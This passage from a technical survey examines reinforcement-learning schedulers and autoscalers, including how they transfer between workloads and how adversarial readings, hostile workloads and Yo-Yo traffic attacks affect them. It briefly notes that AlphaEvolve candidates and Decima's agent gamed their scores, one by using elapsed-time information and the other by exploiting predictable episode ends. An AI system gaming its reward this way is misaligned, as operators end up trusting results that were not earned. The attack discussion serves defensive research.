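Decima's performance with stale readings depended on how stale they were. In the main test, which used the longest delays for which the simulator is calibrated, Decima beat the static division in all 30 runs, by 24–40%. At a quarter of that delay strength, the static division won 24 of 30 runs, by 13,305 time units on average. The researchers checked whether a rounding error could explain the reversal and found none. Each strength had its own random delays, so the results need not change smoothly with strength. Still, mild delays are probably more common in practice than the longest ones, and testing only the longest would have suggested that Decima copes well with lag.

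The result for larger jobs is also fragile. Decima was ahead in only 16 of the 30 runs, and a few runs with very large gains produced most of its average lead.

### A scheduler moved between supercomputers

*RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) tests a larger change of workload by training a scheduler on one supercomputer's jobs and running it on another's. Each job requests a number of processors for a stated time, and the scheduler picks the next job from up to 128 waiting. A small neural network scores each job separately, so a job's place in the queue does not affect its score.

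The agent receives no reward until it has scheduled the last of 256 jobs, when it receives minus their mean bounded slowdown. A job's ordinary slowdown is its waiting time plus its running time, divided by its running time. Bounded slowdown divides by at least 10 seconds and has a minimum of 1, so a few tiny jobs cannot dominate the average. For example, a 1-second job that waits for a minute has an ordinary slowdown of 61 but a bounded slowdown of 6.1.

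Random arrivals made training difficult, as they did for Decima. In one trace, jobs barely wait most of the time under any scheduler, but in rare stretches the mean slowdown reaches 80,000. An agent trained on random stretches of this trace had not converged after 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it first on stretches of moderate difficulty and then on all stretches. They rejected Decima's arrival-specific baselines because a long trace rarely repeats, although a simulator can replay any stretch.

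They then tested agents trained on four workloads, two real (SDSC-SP2 and HPC2N) and two synthetic (Lublin-1 and Lublin-2). They used a fifth workload, from a much larger machine called Intrepid, only for testing. These tests allowed backfilling, which lets other jobs start early if they do not delay the job the scheduler chose. The table gives mean bounded slowdown, where lower is better.

| Jobs from | Best rule | Worst rule | Agent trained on Lublin-1 | Agent trained on SDSC-SP2 | Agent trained on HPC2N | Agent trained on Lublin-2 |
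|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lublin-1 | 73.3 | 307.2 | 58.6 | 93.2 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| SDSC-SP2 | 548.0 | 2,167.8 | 1,364.4 | 397.8 | 746.7 | 1,193.0 |
| HPC2N | 72.0 | 175.1 | 115.9 | 128.7 | 115.8 | 144.5 |
| Lublin-2 | 92.0 | 379.6 | 172.2 | 184.0 | 139.8 | 118.8 |
| Intrepid | 2.73 | 4.12 | 3.63 | 4.56 | 3.99 | 3.58 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent moved to a new workload does no worse than an unsuitable rule, which they say makes the scheduler practical for production. But in one of their tests, the agent trained on SDSC-SP2 did worse than the worst rule on Intrepid's jobs, with a slowdown of 4.56 against 4.12.

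The limit is also loose. On SDSC-SP2, the worst rule's slowdown is four times the best rule's, so an agent can perform very badly and still stay within the limit. The three agents trained on other workloads had 1.9 to 3.4 times the slowdown of the agent trained on SDSC-SP2, and all three did worse than the best rule.

In the table, agents on unfamiliar workloads beat the best rule in only two of 16 results. But an operator with a new workload may not know which rule will be best. Shortest job first was the best rule on both synthetic workloads and the worst on SDSC-SP2. It is fairer to compare the agents with a single fixed rule such as F1, a formula that other researchers had fitted to simulation results. The agent trained on HPC2N beat F1 on three of its four new workloads. The agent trained on Lublin-1 lost to F1 on all four of its new workloads, and an operator would have had no obvious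 way to tell in advance which agent would transfer better.

Small differences in the table may mean little, because each figure is an average over ten sequences of 1,024 jobs, with no measure of spread. Zhang and colleagues also report the slowdown for the agent trained and tested on HPC2N as 86.1 in one place and 115.8 in another.

### Tampering with the agent's readings

The malicious changes in the re-test assume an attacker who can alter the agent's readings but not the system itself. The method, called the fast gradient sign method, comes from research on image recognition. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to reinforcement learning. It changes the inputs x by

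η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is a measure of error that rises as the policy becomes less likely to take the action it currently prefers. For each input, the sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering that input increases J. The attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction.

Small changes to many inputs can together reverse a scheduling decision. Suppose a policy prefers job A to job B by 2 points, and 100 inputs each affect that preference with a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who moves each input by 0.05 in the direction that favours job B shifts the preference by 5 points, so the policy picks job B. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the preference by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 points. Noise in production readings is therefore much less likely than an attack to change a decision, even if it is about as large as the changes in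 such attacks, as Khilji and colleagues argue.

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played four Atari games from images, with more than 28,000 numbers as input. In many cases, changing each number by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Changes computed without access to the agent's network, using another network trained on the same game, were less effective but still lowered scores significantly in most games.

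The attack affected DeepRM's results much less. With ε set to 0.05, it changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states, but DeepRM's lead over the packing rule hardly changed. The attack also lowered the probability that Decima assigned to the targeted action from 0.341 to 0.279, but Decima still outperformed the static division.

Khilji and colleagues tested one possible reason, that many of DeepRM's options are almost equally good, so a changed choice rarely matters. They retrained it to choose among three waiting jobs instead of ten, which should have made a wrong choice matter more, but the attack still did no measurable harm. A version with only one visible job never learned to schedule competently, so they could not use it to test the idea. The results do not support this explanation, and the researchers leave the question open.

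Part of the reason the attack does limited damage to DeepRM may be that it makes the preferred action less likely but does not steer the agent towards the most harmful alternative. A job that DeepRM passes over can still run a little later, whereas one wrong move in Pong can lose a point. An attacker who chose the changes for their long-term effect might do more damage.

Larger changes might also do more damage. With ε at 0.2, DeepRM's simulation never finished. Khilji and colleagues consider changes that large unrealistic and exclude the run from their main results. If the simulation never finished because the agent stopped starting jobs, the same failure on a live cluster would be worse than any slowdown in the table.

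The re-test gave the comparators accurate readings, but an attacker who could falsify readings could also mislead a rule such as HPA. Suppose six replicas run at 70% CPU, HPA's target, and the attacker changes the reading to 35%. HPA would eventually cut the service to three replicas, which would need 140% of their CPU to carry the load. A 5% change in the reading would have no effect, because it falls within HPA's tolerance.

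Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) note in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* that a gradient attack can produce combinations of readings that could not occur in a real system, such as heavy packet loss on a network link with no congestion. A check on the incoming data might catch these combinations, but it would not help if the attacker changed the traffic instead of the readings.

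### Workloads chosen to cause mistakes

Anyone who can send requests to a service can change its workload without access to its monitoring. The agent then receives accurate readings but may respond to them badly. Hè and colleagues built ReGuard, a program that searches for workloads on which a trained agent makes avoidable mistakes. They present it as a test for operators, but an attacker could run a similar search.

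ReGuard is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses the size of each job and the time until the next one. Its reward is regret, the gap between the tested agent's performance and that of the best of several simple rules on the same jobs. If it were rewarded only for making the tested agent perform badly, it could do so by overloading the servers, which would make any controller perform badly.

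On normal workloads, Park's load balancer trailed the best rule by 0.3% on average. On the workloads that ReGuard found, it trailed by 43.5% on average and by 204% in the worst case. One of these workloads had short bursts of large jobs followed by a stream of small ones, and the load balancer sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. Across all of ReGuard's workloads, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 5.6% on normal workloads.

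This behaviour may have the same cause as the reserved server that Mao and colleagues observed, because keeping small jobs off the fast servers helps only while many large jobs need them.

ReGuard also compares the agent's decisions with those of the best rule and derives short conditions for overriding the agent. For example, when a small job arrives while a slow server has a backlog and a fast server has room, the agent must choose from a list of approved servers. These conditions closed 79% of the gap on the hardest workloads and slightly improved results on normal ones. Retraining the agent on hard workloads, by contrast, widened its gap on normal workloads by up to 81%. Unlike a fallback rule triggered by a long queue, the conditions can prevent the queue from forming.

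Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected agent and added further conditions. Three rounds of this reduced the average gap from 33.5% to 2.4%. Each workload found proves that the agent's worst case is at least that bad. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a different search might succeed. ReGuard also controls every job, whereas an attacker would usually control only part of the traffic.

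### Traffic that exploits autoscaling

Attackers can also try to raise the operator's bill. In a Yo-Yo attack, the attacker sends a burst of requests until the autoscaler has added capacity, stops until the autoscaler has removed it, and then starts again. In *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021) tried this against the standard Kubernetes rules on Google's cloud. For ten minutes in every thirty, they added fake requests at 20 times the normal rate.

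The cluster grew from 4 machines to 32. After a burst ended, the extra replicas stayed for five minutes and the machines for another ten, so the operator paid for idle machines during most of each quiet period. Users also got slow responses for the two minutes or so that new machines took to start.

HPA's five-minute wait before removing replicas contributes to this cost, but shortening it would reduce HPA's protection against late readings.

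Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, say that the regular bursts of a Yo-Yo attack make it easy to detect, and they study a subtler attacker who adds smaller amounts of traffic on top of normal peaks. In one experiment on a real cluster, quadrupling the attack traffic cut the extra capacity triggered per unit of traffic by a factor of 3.6. If the attacks lasted equally long, four times the traffic did only about 11% more damage, so a stealthy attacker loses little by sending less.

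How the cloud provider charges also matters. Chamberlain and colleagues calculated the cheapest scaling policy for several pricing schemes. With a minimum charge of one hour, the cheapest policy never removed capacity once it had started, because removing it early saved nothing. As a defence, they tried partly randomising HPA's scaling decisions. Under normal traffic, this reduced per-minute charges to 90.4% of the standard rule's, and the service dropped very few requests.

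None of these experiments attacked an autoscaler trained by reinforcement learning, and there appears to be no published test of one against a Yo-Yo attack. Chamberlain and colleagues calculated their scaling policies from a known model of costs and traffic, not from an agent's experience. Ben David and Bremler-Barr used learning for defence, training a classifier to recognise the attack. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes a program that detects hostile scanning and lowers HPA's maximum from five replicas to one while the scanning lasts. *SPARK* (2026) proposes an autoscaler that adds capacity only for legitimate traffic, and notes that earlier work on autoscaling has largely overlooked this distinction.

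The rewards in the earlier cases do not distinguish fake requests from real ones either. Goodput, for example, counts a fake request answered on time as a success, so it gives an agent no incentive to refuse an attacker's requests before a customer's.

A learned autoscaler might respond to a Yo-Yo attack by keeping its extra capacity permanently. In RLScale-Bench's reward, the penalty for one SLO violation equals the penalty for running 100 replicas for one 15-second step. If a ten-minute burst arrives every half hour and causes ten steps of violations while new replicas start, those violations add a penalty equal to 1,000 replica-steps. Keeping nine spare replicas running through the 20 quiet minutes and those ten steps adds only 810, so an agent trained on this traffic would learn to run all ten replicas all the time. The attacker could then keep the operator's bill at its maximum while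 sending traffic for only a third of the day.

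## Learning inside an existing scheduler

In most of the earlier cases, the agent made the scheduling decisions itself, so a badly trained one could starve jobs or overload a server. An operator can instead keep the existing scheduler and use learning to set only part of it, such as the weights in a formula. This prevents some mistakes from the start, whereas a fallback rule takes over only after trouble begins. The harm a bad policy can still do depends on what the learned part controls.

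### Learned weights for ranking machines

Cluster schedulers such as Kubernetes and Google's Borg choose a machine for each job in two steps. They first filter out machines that cannot run the job, such as those with too little memory or in the wrong region. They then score the remaining machines with several functions, add up the scores and pick the machine with the highest total. One function might favour nearly full machines, which keeps others free for large jobs, and another might favour machines that can fetch the job's data quickly. Schedulers usually weight the functions equally, although the best balance depends on the workload. In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose the weights.

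Suppose a job needs 2 GB of memory, and the scheduler uses one score for packing and one for access to data.

| Machine | Free memory | Packing score | Data score | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 GB | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| B | 12 GB | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| C | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| D | 1 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | Filtered out | Filtered out |

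With equal weights, the job goes to machine A. Doubling the weight on data sends the job to machine B. No weights can send it to machine D, which has no room. Non-negative weights can't send it to machine C either, because any data weight high enough for C to outscore A also makes B outscore C. The restriction therefore excludes some reasonable compromises as well as the impossible choices.

The agent can still make many bad choices. If it put all the weight on packing, it would send every job to the fullest machine with room, where contention might slow the job down. Poor weights also affect every placement until someone changes them.

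### A reward for the best of several tries

Asenov and colleagues' agent tries a set of weights, observes the cluster's performance over a 100-second run, and then tries another set. Its state includes the weights it has already tried and their results. The reward is zero until the last try, when the agent receives

(best score − score with default weights) ÷ score with default weights.

The score gives equal weight to execution time, queueing time and the share of requests completed. The printed formula adds all three, so the scaling presumably gives shorter times higher values. Dividing by the default score makes results comparable between fast and slow clusters.

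Suppose the default weights score 0.50. An agent whose next four tries score 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15 receives a reward of 30%, while one that scores 0.60 every time receives 20%. The reward therefore encourages bold experiments. These do no harm in a simulator, where Asenov and colleagues did all their training and testing, but on a live cluster the three very poor runs would affect users.

The simulated clusters ran serverless functions, short programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The agent trained on three kinds of cluster with 30 to 180 machines. The researchers gave it only a coarse description of each cluster and workload, to discourage it from memorising them. They compared it with the default weights, random search and two standard search methods that use earlier results to choose what to try next. Every search method got five tries, one of which was the default weights.

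| Ten experiments on each | Gain over default weights | Gain over best search method |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters and workloads similar to training | 33% | 20% |
| New clusters and workloads, 200 to 400 machines | 20% | 6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 12% gain over the best search method, which doesn't match the result of either test. Comparing against the default weights favours the agent, because the default is one of the five tries and the best of the five can never score below it. The gain over the search methods better reflects what the agent learned, and it fell by more than two-thirds when the workload shifted.

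Picking the best of several measurements also favours results that were good by chance. *TUNA* (2025), a paper on tuning cloud applications, reports that up to 63.3% of the settings that looked best during tuning can perform at least 30% worse in deployment. An operator should therefore measure the chosen weights again before relying on them.

### How much harm bad settings can do

*SelfTune* (Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) measured the harm done by trying bad settings on a running system. Each method had 50 rounds of 15 minutes to tune 85 settings, such as thread counts, in the social-network benchmark that FIRM used. The table gives the 95th-percentile response time with the best settings found, then how the 95th-percentile response time varied between rounds.

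| Method | With the best settings | Median round | 95th percentile of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin, SelfTune's own method | 19.5 ms | 20.5 ms | 28.3 ms |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.9 ms | 23.3 ms | 76.5 s |
| ε-greedy, which tries settings at random | 20.0 ms | 29.2 ms | 67.6 s |
| DDPG | 20.2 ms | 20.6 ms | 148.5 s |

All four methods improved on the default settings' 31.1 ms, and their final results were almost equally good. But in their worst rounds, three of them made the slowest requests take more than a minute. This happened without any change to the application's code, so keeping the existing software does not limit the damage if bad settings can break it.

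Bluefin avoided such rounds by staying close to settings that worked. It has no neural network and no state. In each round it shifts the settings, w, a small distance δ in a random direction u, receives a reward r, and updates them:

w ← w + (η/δ) r u,

where η sets the speed of learning. With one setting, u is either +1 or −1. If a shift up brings a reward of 0.8 and a shift down brings 0.6, the upward steps are larger, so the setting drifts upwards on average. But a method that takes small steps may stop at a local optimum and miss a better setting further away.

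### A scoring rule found by searching programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, can rewrite the scoring formula itself. A language model proposes edits to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more edits. Google used it to improve a rule in Borg, starting from the version already in production, to reduce stranded resources, such as memory that no job can use because the machine has run out of CPU. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed past workloads.

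If a job would take a share c of a machine's free CPU and a share m of its free memory, the new rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB. A machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 4 CPUs and 80 GB free scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8, because the job would leave 72 GB of memory free but only 2 CPUs.

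In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator's results.

This search over programs produces a fixed formula, not a trained policy. Google preferred it to deep reinforcement learning partly because the code performed better, though it gave no figures. Google DeepMind also says that people can read the code, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. An engineer reading the formula can see that a job requesting no CPU would cause a division by zero, whereas finding a similar fault in a neural network would take a test that happened to trigger it. The formula also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could strand more resources but could not place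 a job where it doesn't fit.

A program search can still exploit a badly chosen score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a function that measures progress in a geometric procedure. In the first few runs, some candidates exploited the score by using information that depends on elapsed time, such as a count of the objects created so far. Decima's agent similarly exploited predictable episode ends. Such a shortcut is easier to spot in a few lines of code than in a network's weights.

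Simpler methods might also have found a rule as good as Borg's. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) tests packing rules with two adjustable numbers. With those numbers set to their best values for each problem, the rules did about as well as ones from an earlier program search. A similarly tuned rule would be useful to compare with Borg's new formula.

### Schedulers for serverless functions

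*(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning inside a single server, where the operating system shares the processor cores among serverless functions. It uses sched_ext, a Linux feature that lets a separate program make scheduling decisions. Every 20 ms, one neural network assigns newly arrived functions to 50 cores. Every 500 ms, another picks one of five limits on how long a function may run before it goes to the back of its core's queue. The queues stay in order of arrival, and fixed thresholds determine when to move waiting functions off busy cores.

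The researchers trained one policy to start functions quickly and another to shorten the time from a function's start to its completion. Customers pay for the time between start and completion, including any time the function spends interrupted. The second policy's reward is mainly a penalty for interruptions.

The first policy's reward is the decrease in a penalty based mainly on N, the number of functions that have not yet started. The penalty's main term, log(1 + 2 log(1 + N)), hardly grows when queues are long, so the agent gets little reward for shortening a long queue. The first waiting function adds 0.87 to this term, but a rise from 500 waiting functions to 1,000 adds only 0.10. Under Decima's penalty, those 500 extra functions would add 500 times as much as the first one.

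Zhao and colleagues trained both policies on 8,285 function calls from the first two minutes of one day in a trace from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They then tested the policies, without further training, on other periods, including a busier evening nine days later. In three of the tests they also replaced some functions with ones limited by memory speed or disk access. The table shows the results for one of these three, which used 8,627 calls from the second day. The times are the published totals divided by the number of calls.

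| Scheduler | Mean wait to start | Mean time from start to completion | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux's Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS) | 0.02 s | 24.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Policy trained to start functions quickly | 1.7 s | 35.8 s | 37.5 s |
| Hybrid, an earlier scheduler for serverless functions | 25.4 s | 17.6 s | 43.0 s |
| Intermediate learned policy | 22.6 s | 16.7 s | 39.2 s |
| First-in-first-out | 73.2 s | 8.8 s | 82.0 s |
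| Policy trained to shorten paid time | 76.2 s | 8.0 s | 84.3 s |

The policy trained to start functions quickly did worse than CFS on both measures, with waits 84 times as long and paid time 47% higher. It also did worse on both in the other two mixed tests. Letting the agent control only cores and time limits did not prevent this. The policy still started functions far sooner than first-in-first-out, so the new traffic had not changed its general behaviour.

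The other policies did better by their own measures. The policy trained to shorten paid time reduced it by 9% compared with first-in-first-out. Zhao and colleagues created the intermediate policy by taking that policy and setting the time limit and a cap on interruptions by hand. The intermediate policy beat Hybrid on both measures in all three mixed tests, and an operator can change its two settings to choose a different compromise without retraining. However, CFS had a shorter time from arrival to completion than every learned policy in the table.

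### What large operators run

Microsoft uses SelfTune to adjust WLM, a scheduler for background tasks on machines that also serve email and documents. This is a documented exception to Khilji and colleagues' statement that operators do not use reinforcement learning in production at scale. At each check, WLM allows one more task to run if CPU, memory, disk and network are all underused, and halves the number allowed if any is overused. SelfTune learns only the time between checks, separately for each machine, from one reward a day.

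In trials on three clusters, Karthikeyan and colleagues compared machines that used SelfTune with a control group in the same cluster. SelfTune raised the median share of submitted tasks that WLM accepted by 178%, 37% and 18%. The largest gain came where the existing interval, 20 minutes, was out of date. In a fourth cluster, completed tasks rose by up to 17%, and the gain disappeared when the researchers turned SelfTune off. From January 2022, Microsoft enabled SelfTune on all the North American clusters of this system, which contain tens of thousands of machines.

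Even this one setting affects safety, because it determines how soon WLM reacts to an overload. In the second cluster, the median interval rose from 6 seconds to about 10 minutes, so WLM might take that long to cut an overloaded machine's background work. The reward there was the share of tasks accepted, with no penalty for worse machine health. Karthikeyan and colleagues nevertheless found no significant change in health.

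*OPPerTune* describes another Microsoft service that uses reinforcement learning to tune software in production. The service also chooses which settings to tune, and it has been deployed on two business applications.

Other large operators have put different kinds of learning into production. Google was using learning in its autoscaler, Autopilot, by 2020. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena, 2023) describes how Amazon's Redshift database service schedules every query using learned predictions of its running time and memory use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls program search a core component of Google's infrastructure and reports further uses in caching and databases, but gives no new figure for Borg.

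*Learning to Schedule* (2025) argues against using reinforcement learning in production schedulers because it often needs complex infrastructure for live training, is hard to integrate, and can reduce performance while it explores. The paper's scheduler instead learns from past Spark jobs to predict how long a new job would take on each machine, then picks the machine with the shortest predicted time.

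SelfTune avoids most of these problems because it learns one number per machine and needed fewer than 50 lines of new code in WLM. It shows that reinforcement learning can work at scale when it tunes a rule-based scheduler, but not that operators trust a trained policy to decide where or when each job runs.
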